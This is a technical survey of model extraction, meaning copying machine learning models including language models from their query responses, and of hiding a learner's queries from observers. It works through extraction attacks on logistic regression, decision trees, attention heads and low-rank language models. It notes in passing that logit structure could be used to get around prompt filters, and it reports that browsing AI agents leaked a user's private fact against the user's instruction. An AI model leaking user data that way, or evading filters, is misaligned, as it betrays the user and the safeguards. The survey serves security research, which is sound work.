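# Model extraction and the privacy of a learner whose queries are watched

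## Who asks, who answers and who watches

Model extraction means building an exact or approximate copy of a machine learning model from its responses to queries. The copier never sees the model's code or parameters, but sends inputs, collects outputs and fits a new model to the pairs. Learner privacy concerns what a learner's queries reveal to someone watching, who may be able to work out what the learner found without making any queries of their own. In the technical sense, a learner has privacy when an observer of the queries has only a low probability of correctly estimating what they learned. Computer security researchers developed the study of model extraction, while researchers in operations research and cryptography developed the study of learner privacy. Both use the same vocabulary, which comes mostly from learning theory.

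### Learning from examples and learning by asking

Suppose a bank uses a model to accept or reject loan applicants. Each applicant is a list of yes-or-no attributes (has a job, owns a home, has defaulted before), and the model is a function $f$ that maps the list to 1 for accept or 0 for reject. The bank is the *model owner*, and someone outside the bank who wants to know $f$ is the *learner*. The function $f$ is the *target* (learning theory calls it the concept). The target is the bank's rule, not the truth about who would repay, so if the bank wrongly rejects a certain kind of good borrower, the learner's copy should too. *Fidelity* is how often the copy and the original agree, whether or not they are right.

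The learner can get information in two ways. A *random example* is an applicant drawn from a fixed distribution, with the bank's decision attached. A loan broker who sees what happens to each client who walks in learns from something close to random examples. A *membership query* is a request for the decision on an applicant the learner chooses, who need not exist. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave the learner both. A routine named EXAMPLES supplied typical positive cases, and a routine named ORACLE classified any case the learner submitted. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studied six kinds of query, of which the membership query is the simplest. It is called a membership query because it treats the target as a set, here the set of all acceptable applicants, and asks whether one applicant belongs to it.

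Angluin already noted that when a human expert answers queries about X-rays of possible tumours, the learner may find it hard to fabricate an X-ray with exactly the features it wants to ask about. This problem mostly disappears when software answers, because a bank's scoring system, for example, returns a decision for an invented applicant just as it does for a real one. For this reason, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, took membership queries as the right model of a copier.

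From whatever it collects, the learner produces a *hypothesis* $h$, its best guess at $f$. It picks $h$ from a *hypothesis class* $H$, the set of candidate functions it is willing to consider. The usual standard of success is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which goes back to Valiant's paper. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must output an $h$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon,$$

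where $D$ is the distribution that applicants come from. In words, the guess is very likely to be wrong on only a small fraction of applicants. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the learner needs both allowances: $\varepsilon$ covers rare applicants who may never turn up in the sample, and $\delta$ covers plain bad luck in the draw.

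Some numbers help here. Suppose there are 20 attributes and the bank's rule is a simple list of conditions, such as "has a job and has never defaulted". For each attribute the rule can demand a yes, demand a no or ignore it, so $H$ contains $3^{20}$ rules, about 3.5 billion. A learner with random examples can begin with all 40 possible conditions and strike out every condition that some accepted applicant fails to meet. What survives agrees with everything the learner has seen. A standard bound, which Servedio reproduces, puts the number of examples that suffice for any such method at

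$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For 5% error and 99% confidence that comes to 532 applicants.

Membership queries make the same job much shorter. The learner takes one applicant whom the bank accepted, changes a single attribute and asks again. The rule depends on that attribute exactly when the decision flips. Twenty queries therefore give the rule exactly, rather than to within $\varepsilon$. No method can do better in the worst case, because $2^{20}$ rules are still possible once the learner has an accepted applicant, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve that number. The *query complexity* of this task, the smallest number of queries that suffices for it, is therefore 20.

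Queries can also save computing time, and for some problems that is the bigger gain. Suppose each applicant has 1,000 attributes and the rule depends on only three of them, in some unknown way. By the bound above, about 580 random examples contain enough information to single out a good rule, but a brute-force search for it has some 166 million sets of three attributes to try. For rules of this kind, with an arbitrary distribution of applicants, Servedio knew of no method that beats such a search. A learner with membership queries can take one accepted and one rejected applicant, switch half of the attributes on which the two differ, and ask for the decision on the result. About ten rounds of this isolate one attribute the rule depends on. This difference in computing time matters for privacy because an observer who could easily learn the rule from ordinary examples would have little reason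 to watch anybody's queries.

### When the target is not in the class

So far the bank's rule has been one of the candidates in $H$. Learning theorists call this the *realizable* case. It is a strong assumption. The bank's real model might be a neural network over hundreds of attributes, while the learner is looking for a short decision tree that a person could read, and then no hypothesis in the class matches the target. This is the *agnostic* case. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, chose the word because the designer of the learning method gives up the belief that the target has a simple explanation. The learner now has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best that its class can do:

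$$\mathrm{error}(h) \leq \min_{g \in H} \mathrm{error}(g) + \varepsilon.$$

If the best short decision tree disagrees with the bank on 4% of applicants and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a tree that disagrees on 5% counts as success.

In the agnostic case, the choice of class limits how good the result can be, and choosing well takes knowledge. A chemist who restricts the search to models built on six particular features of a molecule is drawing on years of experience. A learner may therefore want to hide the class as well as the target. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) note in *Covert Quantum Learning* that a guarantee of hiding the class is meaningful only in an agnostic setting, where different classes lead to different results.

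### Predictions for sale

The membership query was long an abstraction, but companies now sell something very like it. In *machine learning as a service*, a cloud provider hosts models and lets clients use them over the internet, typically for a fee per query. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the client can send inputs and receive outputs but the interface doesn't disclose the model's architecture or parameters. Security people call this black-box access. NIST, the US standards agency, includes "predictions or generations" in its definition of *query access*, so the term covers chatbots as well as credit scorers.

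Owners have reasons to keep the model itself hidden. It cost money to train, it may leak facts about the people in its training data, and if it detects spam or fraud, it works less well once spammers or fraudsters can study it. But owners also want customers, so the interface has to be open to strangers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied this tension in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, and a credit model was among those they attacked. They pointed out that a client who receives only a label, accept or reject, is in exactly the position of a learner with membership queries. Most services at the time returned more, such as a confidence value of 0.83 for "accept", and a copier can use the extra detail.

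On a paid service, query complexity determines how much the learner pays. Tramèr and colleagues reported that Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, the twenty queries that identify the bank's 20-attribute rule would cost one cent.

### A copier watched by the owner, and a customer watched by a rival

In one situation the learner is the copier and the observer is the model owner. A client signs up for the bank's scoring service, pays for predictions and uses them to build a substitute. The client may want to stop paying per query, to learn about the training data, or to test applications on the copy until it finds one that will get past the original. The owner's machines produce the responses, so the owner sees every query and response and can change the responses. Zhao and colleagues list monitoring queries, perturbing outputs and limiting access among a provider's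 options.

This privacy problem is slightly odd because the observer already knows the target. The bank knows its own lending rule and wants to tell from a client's queries whether the client is an ordinary customer or a copier, so a copier has to hide its purpose.

In the other situation, the learner has every right to ask, and a third party wants the answer without paying for it. *Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) gives the example of a firm about to launch a product. The firm wants the price that brings in the most revenue, and it assumes that revenue rises up to that price and falls beyond it. It picks a test price and pays a consultancy to ask customers whether they would buy at that price, and at one slightly higher. If the survey points to 1,000 sales at $20 and 960 at $21, revenue would rise from $20,000 to $20,160, so the best price is above $20. Each survey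 is thus a query with a yes-or-no answer. A competitor can take part in the surveys, or interview people who did, and so learn the test prices but not the overall result. It may then be able to guess the final price before the launch.

The second example comes from *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021). A drug company wants to predict which molecules are active, meaning that they produce a reaction in some biological test, such as binding to a certain protein. If the company describes each molecule by a list of structural features, its problem is the same as the bank's, with molecules in place of applicants. Synthesizing a compound with chosen features and running the test (an assay) is a membership query. Drug companies increasingly pay outside laboratories for this work, and the laboratory necessarily sees both the compounds and the results. It could resell the data to a rival,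 tell the rival what kind of model the company has in mind, charge more for data that look valuable, or save money by reporting faulty results. Anand and colleagues see similar exposure for physicists who must run their experiments on someone else's quantum computer, and for anyone who tells a field team which observations to collect.

| Situation | Whose secret is at stake | Who watches | What the observer sees | Can it alter responses? |
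|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a paid model | The model owner's model; the copier hides its purpose | The model owner | Queries and responses | Yes |
| Testing prices before a launch | The firm's best price | A competitor | Queries only | No |
| Ordering assays from an outside laboratory | The drug company's findings and its hypothesis class | The laboratory | Queries and responses | Yes |

Some cases fall between these rows. Tsitsiklis and colleagues also consider a learner who wants to maximise a weighted sum of several functions and looks up the slope of each function in a database. Whoever runs the database can observe every slope it returns, but the learner keeps the weights private, so the observer can't work out the slope of the weighted sum. Similarly, when a shopper browses for the right size, the retailer sees which items she opens but not whether she finds them too large or too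 small.

The competitor could commission its own surveys, and the laboratory could run its own assays. Tsitsiklis and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the observer has no access to the source of the answers. Canetti and Karchmer let the intermediary change responses but not queries, because a party who can change the queries can arguably learn the function anyway. So hiding the queries protects a learner only against free-riding. This protection is useful when each answer takes a customer survey or a week in a laboratory, but much less so when an answer costs a twentieth of a cent.

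In every row of the table, the mathematical question is what a record of queries reveals. The queries and responses together form the *transcript*. In the bank example, the transcript consists of twenty invented applicants and twenty decisions, and anyone who knows the starting applicant can work out the rule from it just as the learner did. The learner would have sent the same twenty applicants whatever the rule was, so the queries alone don't show which attributes count. A learner who chooses each query based on the previous answer is more exposed, because the choice then carries some information about that answer. How much it carries, and what is needed to prevent this, depends on what the observer can see and how much computing it can do. The mathematics is the same whether or not the learner deserves the protection. As Canetti and Karchmer point out, a method that conceals a drug company's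 aims from its laboratory could also help a copier evade a model owner who monitors queries.

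## How a model can be copied from its answers

Twenty queries were enough to recover the bank's 20-attribute rule because the copier knew what kind of rule to look for. When the hypothesis class is known, each response eliminates every candidate that would give a different answer, and well-chosen queries soon leave only one. Many commercial models are vulnerable in the same way because outsiders know their general form and are missing only some of the numbers in it.

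### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is the easiest case, and in 2016 every service that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed supported it. The model has a weight for each of its $d$ features, written together as $w$, and a constant $b$ called the bias. It adds up the weighted features and squeezes the total into a probability, which the service returns as its confidence value:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

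Anyone who sees $p$ can undo the squeezing by computing $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, known as the logit of $p$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = w\cdot x + b.$$

The copier chose $x$ and received $p$, so this is a linear equation whose only unknowns are the $d$ weights and the bias. The copier can solve for all of them with $d+1$ queries, as long as no equation follows from the others. Inputs picked at random almost always meet this condition.

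A copier can recover a logistic regression model with two features from three queries. It queries $(0,0)$ and gets 0.5, whose logit is 0, so the intercept $b$ is 0. It queries $(1,0)$ and gets 0.731, whose logit is 1, so the first weight is 1. It queries $(0,1)$ and gets 0.269, whose logit is $-1$, so the second weight is $-1$. The copier now has the whole model and can work out for itself that the input $(3,1)$ would score 0.881.

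Copying the model takes $d+1$ queries, however many records the owner trained it on. The copier can send them all in one batch, since no query depends on an earlier response. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic models trained on public data with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices, each copy would have cost less than ten cents.

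The method also works on models with several classes and on small neural networks, but their equations are not linear, so the copier has to fit the parameters numerically. Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters. The copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs when they used half as many queries as unknowns, and on 99.96% when they used five times as many queries as unknowns.

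Some copies also expose training data. One variant of logistic regression keeps actual training examples among its parameters, and solving its equations recovered recognisable images of the handwritten digits it was trained on. An earlier attack on a face-recognition model could reconstruct the faces of the 40 people in the training data, but it queried the model directly and took about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues first copied such a model with about 41,000 queries, then ran the attack on the copy offline.

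### Following the branches of a tree

Equation solving fails on decision trees. A tree sends each applicant through a series of tests (is income above 40,000?) to an endpoint called a leaf, and everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same decision with the same confidence. The confidence value doesn't vary smoothly with the input, so the copier has no equations to solve. But the value often differs from leaf to leaf, and the *path-finding* attack by Tramèr and colleagues uses it to identify which leaf an input reached.

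Suppose an applicant who earns 50,000 gets "accept" with confidence 0.83. The copier changes only the income. The confidence is 0.64 at zero and 0.91 at 100,000, so there must be a threshold on each side of 50,000. The copier finds these thresholds, say 40,000 and 60,000, by repeatedly halving the two intervals. Doing the same with every other feature gives the complete conditions for reaching that applicant's leaf. Each change in confidence along the way also reveals an applicant in a different leaf, and the copier repeats the process from there until no unvisited leaves remain.

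BigML, one of the services, also accepted queries with missing values and returned the value at the internal branch where the computation stopped. This let the copier start with an empty query at the top of the tree and work downwards. For a tree with 318 leaves, this reduced the number of queries from about 101,000 to 30,000. The basic path-finding attack is less accurate when many leaves share the same label and confidence value. On a tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct pairs of label and confidence value, it matched 92% of test inputs, while the top-down version still recovered the whole tree.

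Tramèr and colleagues then ran their attacks on two live services, using models in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's.

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
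| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on how people like their steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Copying the two Amazon models cost 7 and 15 cents. Amazon sorted some numeric inputs into undisclosed bins before passing them to the model, so the copiers used some of their queries to find the edges of the bins. The models were simple, and the copiers could guess their type if the service didn't reveal it.

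### When the service returns only a label

An owner can respond by withholding, rounding or perturbing the confidence values. If the service returns only "accept" or "reject", the copier has to search for the *decision boundary*, where the label changes.

In the two-feature example, the boundary is the line where the two features are equal. The copier knows that the model accepts $(1,0)$ and rejects $(0,2)$, so the boundary crosses the segment between them. The copier queries the midpoint, $(0.5, 1)$, and the model rejects it, so the crossing lies in the half nearer to $(1,0)$. Ten halvings locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the segment's length. Two crossings determine a line, and with $d$ features, $d$ crossings in general position determine the boundary. The copier cannot recover the scale of the weights, because weights of $(1,-1)$ and $(2,-2)$ produce identical labels, so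 it can reproduce every decision but not the probabilities.

Lowd and Meek published an attack of this kind in 2005. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. They needed fewer queries, with slightly worse results, when they used retraining. This method trains a model on the responses to some random inputs, queries the inputs that the model is least certain about, and trains again. With 827 queries on average, the copy matched the target on over 99% of inputs. Neural networks were harder to copy, taking about 108,000 queries to reach agreement on 99.2% of test inputs, and choosing the queries strategically gave little benefit over choosing them at random. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a network this way would save any money compared with paying for predictions.

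Picking the inputs that the current model is least certain about is a standard technique in *active learning*, which aims to train models with few labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues formalized the connection to extraction. They define an extraction attack on a class as successful with $q$ queries if, for every target in the class, the copier's error is at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability. An active learner that may invent its own inputs must meet the same condition, so a copier can run any such learner's algorithm as an extraction attack with the same query complexity.

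Copiers can use many existing algorithms for learning from chosen queries. For linear classifiers with $d$ features and allowed error $\varepsilon$, one such algorithm needs roughly $2d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, whereas a learner with random examples needs about $d/\varepsilon$. Making the copy ten times more precise therefore adds a fixed number of queries instead of multiplying the number by ten. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated that nine cents' worth of Amazon queries would copy most linear classifiers from labels alone.

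If extraction is active learning, it shouldn't need far fewer queries than active learning does. Yet some extraction papers report copying neural networks with one or two thousand queries, which is better than published active learning results. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) attributes most of this apparent advantage to data the copier already had. If that is right, the experiments overstate how much the copier learns from the target's answers.

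### What counts as a copy

So far "copy" has meant several different things, which *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts by difficulty.

Exact extraction, which recovers a model's architecture and parameters, is impossible for most neural networks from responses alone. Their usual building block is the *ReLU*, a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a unit and halving those that lead out of it changes the parameters without changing any response. A copier can at best achieve *functional equivalence*, where the two models agree on every possible input. Fidelity is a weaker goal that only requires agreement on inputs from some distribution of interest. Task accuracy requires correct answers rather than agreement with the target, so an accurate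 copy would accept the good borrowers whom the bank wrongly rejects. Accuracy is enough for someone who only wants to stop paying for predictions, but finding transactions that a fraud detector will miss requires fidelity, including on unusual inputs.

A copier with plenty of unlabelled data can become accurate with few queries. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the target read house numbers in photographs with 97.4% accuracy. The copier had about 73,000 unlabelled photographs of this kind and queried the target on only 250 of them. It reached 95.8% accuracy with a training method that also learns from unlabelled images, and 79.3% without it, which fits the argument of *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. The gains were smaller against a large image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The copier had this target label about 130,000 images and trained on the results. Its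 best model scored 64.5%, compared with 62.5% for the same method using the images' ordinary labels and 84.2% for the target itself.

Fidelity is harder to raise by retraining. Jagielski and colleagues trained the same kind of network repeatedly on the same small pictures of clothing, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The resulting models agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images and on about 60% of inputs that were pure noise. Holding those random choices fixed raised agreement on the test images only to 93.7%, because graphics hardware introduces small variations. Even a copy trained on the owner's entire training set would therefore differ from the target on some inputs. The 93% ceiling is specific to that data set, where the models were right about 90% of the time. On the easier data set of house numbers, a copy made with 4,000 queries reached 97.6%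 fidelity.

A copier can do better by recovering the weights directly. As the input to a ReLU network moves along a straight line, the output follows a chain of straight segments, and each kink marks the point where one unit switches on or off. The difference between the slopes on either side of a kink reveals the weights leading into that unit, up to scale and sign. Jagielski and colleagues used this to copy networks with one hidden layer, given raw outputs at full 64-bit precision. Cryptographers have since worked on deeper networks, on convolutional networks (the kind common in image recognition) and on attacks that need only labels. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites more than ten papers of this kind. The cost of working from labels is evidently in dispute, since one of those papers, by Ito, Miura and Todo, has the title *Is the hard-label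 cryptanalytic model extraction really polynomial?*

No method can copy every network efficiently. Jagielski and colleagues described a network with only $3k$ hidden units whose output is zero everywhere except on a fraction $p^{-k}$ of the possible inputs, where $p$ is the number of values a feature can take. The zero outputs don't reveal where the exception is, so a copier has to guess. For 8-bit pixels $p$ is 256, so finding the exception can take up to 17 million queries when $k = 3$ and about $10^{19}$ when $k = 8$. Anyone proposing an efficient method for exact copying therefore has to assume that the target doesn't behave like this.

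### Commercial services seven years on

In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and Pang (2023) returned to commercial services, this time those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the face-recognition company Face++. The services' models recognised emotions in photographs of faces or judged the sentiment of written reviews. They were deep networks of unknown design, so the copiers could not extract them by solving equations. Instead, they had the services label existing data sets and trained their own networks on the results.

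Fidelity ranged from 63% to 85%. On one set of faces it was 63.5% against Amazon and 84.0% against Microsoft, though part of this gap may be because Amazon sorts emotions into eight categories and the others use seven. These figures are far below the perfect scores of 2016, but they don't show that the services had become better protected, because the 2016 attacks solved for the parameters of simple models, while the later ones trained one deep network to imitate another.

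Liang and colleagues also found that several refinements from the laboratory did little against real services. Active learning saved few queries and sometimes made the copy worse. Learning from unlabelled images helped less than Jagielski and colleagues had reported, and the design of the copier's network hardly mattered. These results don't contradict the equivalence between extraction and active learning, which guarantees only that a good active learner makes a good copier. Excellent active learners exist for linear classifiers, but the ones tried here, on deep networks that process images of faces, were barely better than random selection.

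### Explanations as answers

Besides a prediction and a confidence value, some services return a *counterfactual explanation*, which tells a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, such as an income 3,000 higher. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) cites the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act as one reason why services increasingly offer explanations. A counterfactual explanation is useful to the applicant, but it also gives someone copying the model a point on the decision boundary without any search.

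For a linear classifier, one such point can give the copier the whole boundary if the service measures "smallest change" as ordinary distance, because the shortest path from a point to a line is perpendicular to the line. In the two-feature example, the nearest boundary point to $(1,0)$ is $(0.5,0.5)$, and the step between them, $(-0.5,0.5)$, is proportional to the weights. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), researchers proved upper bounds this year on the number of queries needed for linear classifiers, and the copier needs additional prediction queries if the service returns *robust* counterfactuals, which are chosen to stay valid under small changes.

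Khouna and colleagues' algorithm copies decision trees and ensembles such as random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. It starts with the entire input space as one box. It queries the box's centre and asks for a counterfactual, the nearest input in the box with a different label. Suppose the box is the unit square, with centre $(0.5,0.5)$, and the counterfactual is $(0.5,0.4)$. Only the second feature has changed, so the model must have a threshold at 0.4 on that feature. The algorithm cuts the box in two there and repeats this in each part. If a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label, and that part of the copy is finished. Once no unexamined boxes remain, the copy is functionally equivalent to the target.

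The number of queries depends on how the thresholds combine. Khouna and colleagues compared their copier with an imaginary one that knows the tree in advance and only has to verify it. If the tree has $n$ thresholds over $m$ features, their copier needs at most

$$\frac{2\left(1+\frac{n}{m}\right)^m-1}{2n+1}$$

times as many queries, and no other algorithm that works by cutting up the space can guarantee a better ratio. With 20 thresholds spread over two features, the ratio is about 6. With the same 20 thresholds over five features, it is about 152. Real trees seem to be kinder than this worst case. In the experiments the algorithm recovered decision trees exactly, with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. It also copied random forests, which path-finding can't do, although the forests came from a single data set with five features.

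The guarantee holds only if the service returns the nearest counterfactual, not merely a near one, and lets the copier restrict the search to a box of its choice. Khouna and colleagues met these conditions by using an exact optimisation solver to generate the explanations. The proof does not cover a service that uses a quick heuristic or ignores requests for a particular region.

### Proofs for language models

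Researchers have recently proved similar results for parts of language models. A central component of these models, *attention*, weighs the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words, represented as lists of $d$ numbers) against one another. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) considered a single attention unit, or head, whose parameters are a matrix $W$ that sets the weights and a vector $v$ that turns the weighted tokens into one output number. When the input is a single token, that token gets all the weight, so $d$ such queries reveal $v$. With two tokens, the weighting formula reduces to the logistic function from the start of this section, which the copier can invert to get a linear equation in the entries of $W$. Recovering both $W$ and $v$ takes $d^2+d$ queries in total.

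Real models use many heads at once, and the copier sees only the sum of their outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that the parameters are then not recoverable in general. If two heads share the same $W$, for instance, only the sum of their vectors affects the output. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, got around this by merging such heads and recovering the rest. Their copier sends one altered token followed by $m$ copies of another. Apart from a constant, the response is a sum of terms

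$$\frac{c_h r_h}{m + r_h},$$

one for each head $h$, where $c_h$ and $r_h$ depend on that head's parameters. Responses for $2H$ values of $m$ pin down this function and so separate the contributions of $H$ heads. Further queries establish which contributions belong to the same head. The total is exactly $4Hd^2-2H+1$ queries, or 65,529 for four heads and 64-number tokens.

Both results are about a single layer. They assume the copier can submit any list of numbers as a token, but a chatbot accepts only text. The exact versions also assume outputs of unlimited precision. With slightly inaccurate outputs, Kim and Kim could bound the error only by a constant that depends on the target and can be arbitrarily large. Less has been recovered from deployed models. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the width of production language models and the matrix of their last layer. That layer expands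 a short internal vector into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. All the score lists therefore lie in a space of low dimension, and a copier who collects enough of them can measure that dimension, which gives the model's width.

Another approach ignores the parameters and treats a language model as a source of text. The model defines a table with a row for every possible prompt and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation after that prompt. The table has *rank* $S$ if every row is a weighted combination of the same $S$ rows. A hidden Markov model, an early kind of language model that is always in one of $S$ hidden states, has such a table because the prompt affects the probabilities of continuations only through the probability of each state.

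Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, proved that a copier can efficiently learn every model of this kind. The copier needs only *conditional queries*, in which it picks a prompt and receives a randomly sampled continuation but no probabilities. With probability at least $1-\eta$, it produces a text generator within $\eta$ of the original in *total variation distance*, meaning that the probabilities the two give to any event differ by at most $\eta$. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and $1/\eta$.

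The copier looks for a small set of prompts whose rows can be combined, with modest coefficients, into all the others. To generate text, it updates these coefficients after each token. Small errors compound with every update and can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Liu and Moitra prevent this by using an optimisation at each step to pull the estimate back towards a valid distribution. An earlier algorithm by Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang worked only for low-rank models that met an extra condition.

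Choosing the prompts is essential. Copying a model from random samples of text alone is probably infeasible, because even simple low-rank models can encode *learning parity with noise*, the problem of recovering a secret string of bits from the parities of random subsets of its bits when some of those parities have been flipped. Researchers widely believe that this problem takes too long for any computer to solve.

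Modern language models are not hidden Markov models, and whether they have low rank in some useful sense is an empirical question. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of logits instead of probabilities, with up to 10,000 prompts and as many continuations. Across a wide range of open models, low-rank tables approximated these tables well, and the quality hardly changed with table size. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training but appeared early on. It allowed them to express a prompt as a combination of unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, query the model only on those, and assemble a coherent continuation of the original. They note that someone might use this to get around filters that screen prompts.

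Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) followed this with *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, which gives a learning algorithm for the realistic case where a model's logit table has only approximately low rank. But the algorithm needs more access than Liu and Moitra's, because it uses the logits of every token in the vocabulary after any prompt. A simplified version, run on a very small model that writes children's stories, produced readable but clumsy sentences.

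The paper states openly that its measurements fall far short of the theorem's assumption. The proof requires the approximation error to fall like $1/d^{C}$ as the permitted rank $d$ grows, for some large constant $C$. In the open model tested, the error fell like $1/d^{0.1}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times the rank. The measurements support the general picture of low-rank structure, but the theorem doesn't yet apply to a model like this one.

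Even where the assumptions hold, these theorems have limits. A polynomial number of queries can still be too many to afford, and neither of the low-rank papers estimates the cost of copying a commercial model. The theorems yield a copy that generates text, not the original's weights. The copy is close to the original only on average over the text that the original tends to produce, so its continuation of a rare prompt could be completely wrong. The proofs also assume that the service answers every query truthfully, however many the copier sends. In practice, people copy large language models by distillation, which means training their own model on the target's outputs. Distillation needs none of these assumptions but comes with no guarantee.

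## What the questions alone reveal

An observer who sees a learner's queries but not the responses can often work out the responses. Suppose the firm that tests prices before a launch knows that its best price is at least $15.00 and less than $25.24, a range of 1,024 cents, and wants to find that price to the cent. A competitor sees the test prices but not the results.

### Reading the answers off the test prices

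The firm's quickest method is *bisection*, which tests the middle of the remaining range each time. Suppose the best price is 18.37. The firm first tests 20.12 and finds that the best price is lower. The range is now 15.00 to 20.12, so it tests 17.56 and finds that the best price is higher. It then tests 18.84, 18.20, 18.52, 18.36, 18.44, 18.40, 18.38 and 18.37. The ten surveys halve the range ten times, narrowing it from 1,024 cents ($2^{10}$) to a single cent.

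The competitor can work out the first nine survey results from the test prices. If the first survey had pointed upwards, the second test price would have been 22.68. It was 17.56, so the first survey pointed downwards. The competitor can infer each of the next eight results from the test price that followed it. No later query depends on the tenth result, so the competitor is left with two candidates, 18.36 and 18.37. It could also ignore the rest of the search and copy the last test price, which is never off by more than a cent.

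Xu (2019) points out in *Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning* that this search is an instance of learning with membership queries. The target is a *threshold function*, which is 0 for every price below the best one and 1 from there up, and each survey returns its value at one price. Thresholds are harder to learn privately than the bank's rule, for which the learner could fix all its queries in advance. A survey at 24.00 doesn't help distinguish 18.36 from 18.37, so an accurate search must include several queries close to the target, wherever the target is. Xu calls this *action-information proximity* and expects privacy to require many more queries in any learning problem that has it.

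The same exposure exists when companies train models on other people's devices. In *federated learning*, a central server sends a model's current parameters to many users' devices, each device computes a correction from its own data, and the server combines the corrections and sends out new parameters. The parameters are the queries and the corrections are the responses. Xu, Xu and Yang (2019), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, note that anyone can join as a user and receive the parameters, and that the last set is a fairly good approximation of the finished model. To see the responses as well, an eavesdropper would have to intercept the corrections from all the other users, which is much harder.

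Some searches don't leak, because the learner knows enough about the problem to plan every query in advance. Suppose the firm knew that its revenue was a quadratic function of price, and that a survey could measure the exact slope of the revenue curve instead of only its direction. If revenue rises by 300 dollars per dollar of price at 16.00 and falls by 100 at 24.00, the slope drops by 50 for each dollar in between and reaches zero at 22.00, where revenue peaks. The firm needs only two surveys, and the competitor sees 16.00 and 24.00 whatever the answer is. Xu, Xu and Yang (2021), in *Learner-Private Convex Optimization*, use the quadratic case to show that assumptions about the shape of the curve matter. They also prove that if the firm knows only that the curve has a single peak and bends downwards throughout, measuring exact slopes doesn't let it search any faster in the worst case than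 learning the direction alone.

### Measuring what the observer still doesn't know

Tsitsiklis and colleagues turned the pricing problem into a general model, *private sequential learning*. They rescale the range to $[0,1)$, and the target is a number $v^*$ in it. The learner sends queries $q_1, q_2, \dots$ one at a time and learns for each whether $v^* \geq q_k$. It must end with an estimate that is certain to be within $\varepsilon/2$ of the target, whatever the target is. The observer needs only an estimate within $\delta/2$. For the firm, $\varepsilon$ is one cent, which is $1/1024$ after rescaling. Let $\delta$ be $1/8$, or 128 cents, so that the competitor can use an estimate that is off by up to 64 cents.

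The observer also knows the learner's strategy, meaning the rule that picks each query based on earlier responses, but doesn't see any random numbers the rule uses. This assumption is generous to the observer, so a privacy guarantee that holds under it also holds against anyone who knows less.

In most privacy problems, somebody already has a secret and tries not to reveal it. In *private information retrieval*, a problem in cryptography, a client knows which database record it wants and tries to fetch it without revealing which one to the database. AI agents that browse the web for a user face a similar problem. *AgentTell* (2026) reports that agents which had read a private fact on one website revealed it through their actions on another in 61.1% of sessions, although the user had told them not to disclose it. The firm's problem is different because it learns its best price only through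 the surveys, which the competitor is watching.

To measure how much the competitor has learned, Tsitsiklis and colleagues define the *information set*. For a sequence of queries $\bar q$, this is the set of all targets that could have led the learner to send exactly those queries:

$$\mathcal{I}(\bar q) = \{x \in [0,1) : \Pr[\text{the learner sends } \bar q \mid v^* = x] > 0\}.$$

After the bisection above, the information set is the two-cent interval from 18.36 up to 18.38. A larger information set generally means more privacy, but it isn't obvious how to measure its size.

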